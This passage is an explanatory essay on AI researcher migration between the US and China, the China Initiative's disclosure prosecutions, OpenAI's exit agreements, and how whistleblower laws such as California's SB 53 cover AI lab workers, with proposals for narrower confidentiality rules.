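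Chinese-origin AI researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. But even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the world's best open models.

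The drop in new arrivals is a bigger worry. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. According to Fortune (2026), more still move to the country than leave it.

The chart that goes with the 89% figure shows net flows, or arrivals minus departures, which can fall sharply even when arrivals don't. For example, if arrivals fell by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800, while departures rose from 500 to 745, the net gain would fall by 89%, from 500 to 55. Stanford HAI also doesn't say what caused the change.

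Restrictions probably account for some of the Chinese students and researchers who don't come to the United States. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Those withdrawals don't show that the students preferred to study elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang also point to long visa delays and to customs officers who searched researchers' phones and laptops.

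China has become more attractive at the same time. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, about a third had stayed there in 2019 and 68% in 2025. Of those who went abroad for a graduate degree, 12% had returned in 2019 and 28% in 2025. Some returnees told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed fierce competition and long hours. The state's Qiming programme offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus grants and help with housing. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* applies the same figures to Britain, which also depends on foreign researchers but hasn't had America's restrictions. If fewer Chinese graduates are going to Britain too, American policy can't be the only cause.

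China's own rules might now discourage researchers abroad from going home, because they may need permission to leave again. The Economist's figures can't show whether this is happening, because they come from December 2025, before reports emerged that private AI staff needed such approval. Figures from the next few conferences will be a better guide. A fall in the share of returnees, especially among people with spouses and children abroad, would suggest that the controls discourage researchers from returning as well as keeping others in China.

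Yang Chung-hsin, a civil servant, warned in the Taipei Times in 2022 that companies might stop working with the government because Taiwan's travel permit rule restricts their staff. The rule applies only when the state pays for more than half of a project, so a company can avoid it by taking a smaller subsidy or none. The state would then lose influence over the research it considers most sensitive. Yang thought that raising Taiwan's relatively low industrial wages would do more to keep engineers.

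### From a missing disclosure to a criminal charge

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft. It also targeted university researchers who had left Chinese appointments or funding off official forms.

Prosecutors could bring two charges against researchers who left something out of their disclosures. One was making a false statement to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. The other was wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, on the argument that the researcher had obtained a grant by deception. Neither charge required evidence that the researcher had passed a secret to anyone.

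MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in 2021. Almost nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of them. Nineteen of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and 23 concerned what officials called research integrity, mostly failures to disclose.

Several of the best-known prosecutions of academics fell apart:

| Researcher | Accusation | Outcome |
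|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen, MIT | Left Chinese ties off an Energy Department grant application | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, after department officials said the form hadn't required him to list them |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a post at a Beijing university from NASA | The jury couldn't agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Hid a post at a Chinese university | The jury convicted him on four counts; the trial judge threw out three and an appeal court the last, in July 2024 |
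| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about his role in the Thousand Talents Plan and his income from China | The jury convicted him in December 2021; he served two days in prison and six months of house arrest |

Tao's appeal depended on whether his false statement was material, meaning capable of influencing a government decision. He had made it on a form for his university, and the appeals court found too little evidence that it could have affected any grant. The court ruled almost five years after his arrest.

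Researchers could lose their careers without a trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists over undeclared foreign ties. Science magazine reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists involved had lost their jobs. Four in five of the 246 were Asian. A funding agency's right to ask questions is easier to defend than a prosecution, but a scientist who resigns under pressure may never get a hearing.

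### The government's defence

The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said his review had found no sign that bias drove the cases and that prosecutors had acted on genuine security concerns. He accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had given the harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He promised a higher bar for prosecuting researchers over disclosure and said the department would keep pursuing espionage by the Chinese state.

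Some of the initiative's cases support him. A jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Lieber's case shows that the disclosure rules can also catch serious concealment. Lieber, who wasn't of Chinese origin, had a contract with a university in Wuhan that promised him up to $50,000 a month.

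Funding agencies also have a good reason to want full disclosure, because they can't tell whether a researcher has promised the same work to someone else unless she lists her other commitments. Beijing's recruitment programmes largely targeted people of Chinese origin, so even an unbiased investigation would have many suspects of Chinese origin.

That last argument explains some of the imbalance, but it doesn't justify bringing weak cases. Prosecutors could have asked the Energy Department what its form required before they arrested Chen. Busy academics often make innocent omissions on forms, and investigators who examine one group much more closely will find more of that group's omissions.

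### What scientists did next

Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese reported feeling racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9% of other researchers.

Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

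The same researchers also tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on scientific papers. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. The initiative can't account for the whole rise, because the pandemic, better pay in China and family reasons overlap with this period, but the timing fits the scientists' survey answers.

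People who stayed may have become less productive. Jia, Roberts and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with partners in China with similar scientists whose partners were in other countries. After the NIH inquiries began in 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners fell behind in the number and influence of their papers. The pandemic disrupted work with other countries too, so the comparison accounts for some of its effect, but China's borders stayed closed longer.

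For a security agency, the most worrying result is researchers' wish to avoid federal grants. A researcher who takes private money instead no longer has to fill in the disclosure forms, so harsh enforcement can leave the government knowing less about foreign ties.

### When a leak rule silences a warning

Confidentiality duties that protect a training method can also stop a researcher from telling anyone that a model is dangerous. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused even though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

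After the report, OpenAI released former staff from the promise, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat could work without being carried out, because most people with that much money at stake would sign and keep quiet, and outsiders couldn't know how many of them had something to say.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for reporting. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

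It can also be unclear whether someone has leaked a secret or raised an alarm, so a rule against leaks may help remove a person who was trying to prevent them. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document about safety with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had earlier sent the board a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies, and he believed this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to it.

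### Which laws protect AI workers

No single law protects everyone at a frontier lab who reports a danger, so a worker has to find one that covers her job and her concern.

| Law | Reports it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act (SB 53), since January 2026 | Reports by safety staff of catastrophic risks or violations of the act | Most other employees, contractors and lesser harms |
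| California's general whistleblower law | Reports by any employee of a suspected breach of law | Dangers that break no law |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets given in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected crime or breach of law | Doesn't protect the person's job |
| SEC whistleblower rules | Reports of possible securities violations | Safety problems that didn't mislead investors |
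| EU Whistleblower Directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Reports by workers of violations of the AI Act | Dangers outside the AI Act |

SB 53, the closest fit, bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from punishing them for doing so. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

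These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer at the same lab who overhears that colleagues hid a failed test would have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which would protect her only if she thought hiding it was illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide, including contractors, who report dangers or breaches of law.

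Taiwan's whistleblower law, in force since July 2025, covers government bodies and state-controlled companies. It does not protect an engineer at a private chipmaker, even though she can go to prison under the National Security Act for disclosing secrets about a listed technology to the wrong person.

### How to write the exemption

A confidentiality agreement can protect secrets and still let people report problems. The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires US employers to mention its whistleblower immunity in any agreement with a worker about confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the act.

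A legal notice copied from the statute won't help many people, because it covers only suspected violations of law and few engineers will know what that includes. A better clause would allow anyone to report a serious safety concern to a named public authority, state that they don't have to tell the company before or after reporting, and promise that they won't lose any equity for a report made in good faith.

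The company can reasonably ask for some care in return. Someone who reports that a model can help design a pathogen doesn't need to attach the design, and an official who needs the details can collect them through a secure channel. The clause doesn't have to cover posting a training method on social media. It is harder to decide whether it should cover reports to journalists. A rule that allows reports only to officials depends on those officials acting, and OpenAI changed its exit agreements only after a press report. The EU directive also protects people who go public when the authorities haven't responded in time or when the danger is imminent.

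### Designs that cost less

Many of these problems come from rules that cover too many people for too long. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 10% leave each year, and everyone who leaves wants to join a rival. A 12-month noncompete for all staff would remove 500 years of expert work from the industry annually. A six-month restriction on only the 50 people with the most sensitive know-how would remove 2.5 years. The narrower rule wouldn't prevent leaks by the other 4,950 employees, but most of them have much less to reveal.

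| Design | Cost it reduces | What the employer or government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most sensitive roles | Lost mobility and innovation | Some control over everyone else |
| Short restrictions at full pay | Lost income; bans the employer doesn't really need | Money, and protection for slow-ageing secrets |
| Written reasons | Mistaken identity and misread forms | Some secrecy about sources |
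| A quick, independent appeal | Careers lost to weak cases | Time, and the last word |
| No penalty for late honest disclosure | Fear of correcting a form | The chance to punish some past omissions |

As with garden leave, full pay gives the employer a reason to restrict only people whose knowledge a rival could still use.

Appeals have to be fast. Tao eventually cleared his name, but few scientists can keep a laboratory running through five years of litigation. A deadline for a first independent review, such as 30 days, would help more than another level of appeal. In the meantime, the employer could limit the person's access and keep paying them.

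Protection for late disclosure is the hardest of these designs to win political support for. Justice Department officials considered an amnesty for academics who came forward about past foreign funding but never adopted one. The objection is that a real agent could use it to escape punishment. A well-drafted rule would prevent most of that by forgiving only the lateness, so prosecutors could still charge any theft or spying the disclosure revealed. It would also apply only to people who came forward before investigators contacted them, and an agent who used it would have to tell the government who was paying him.
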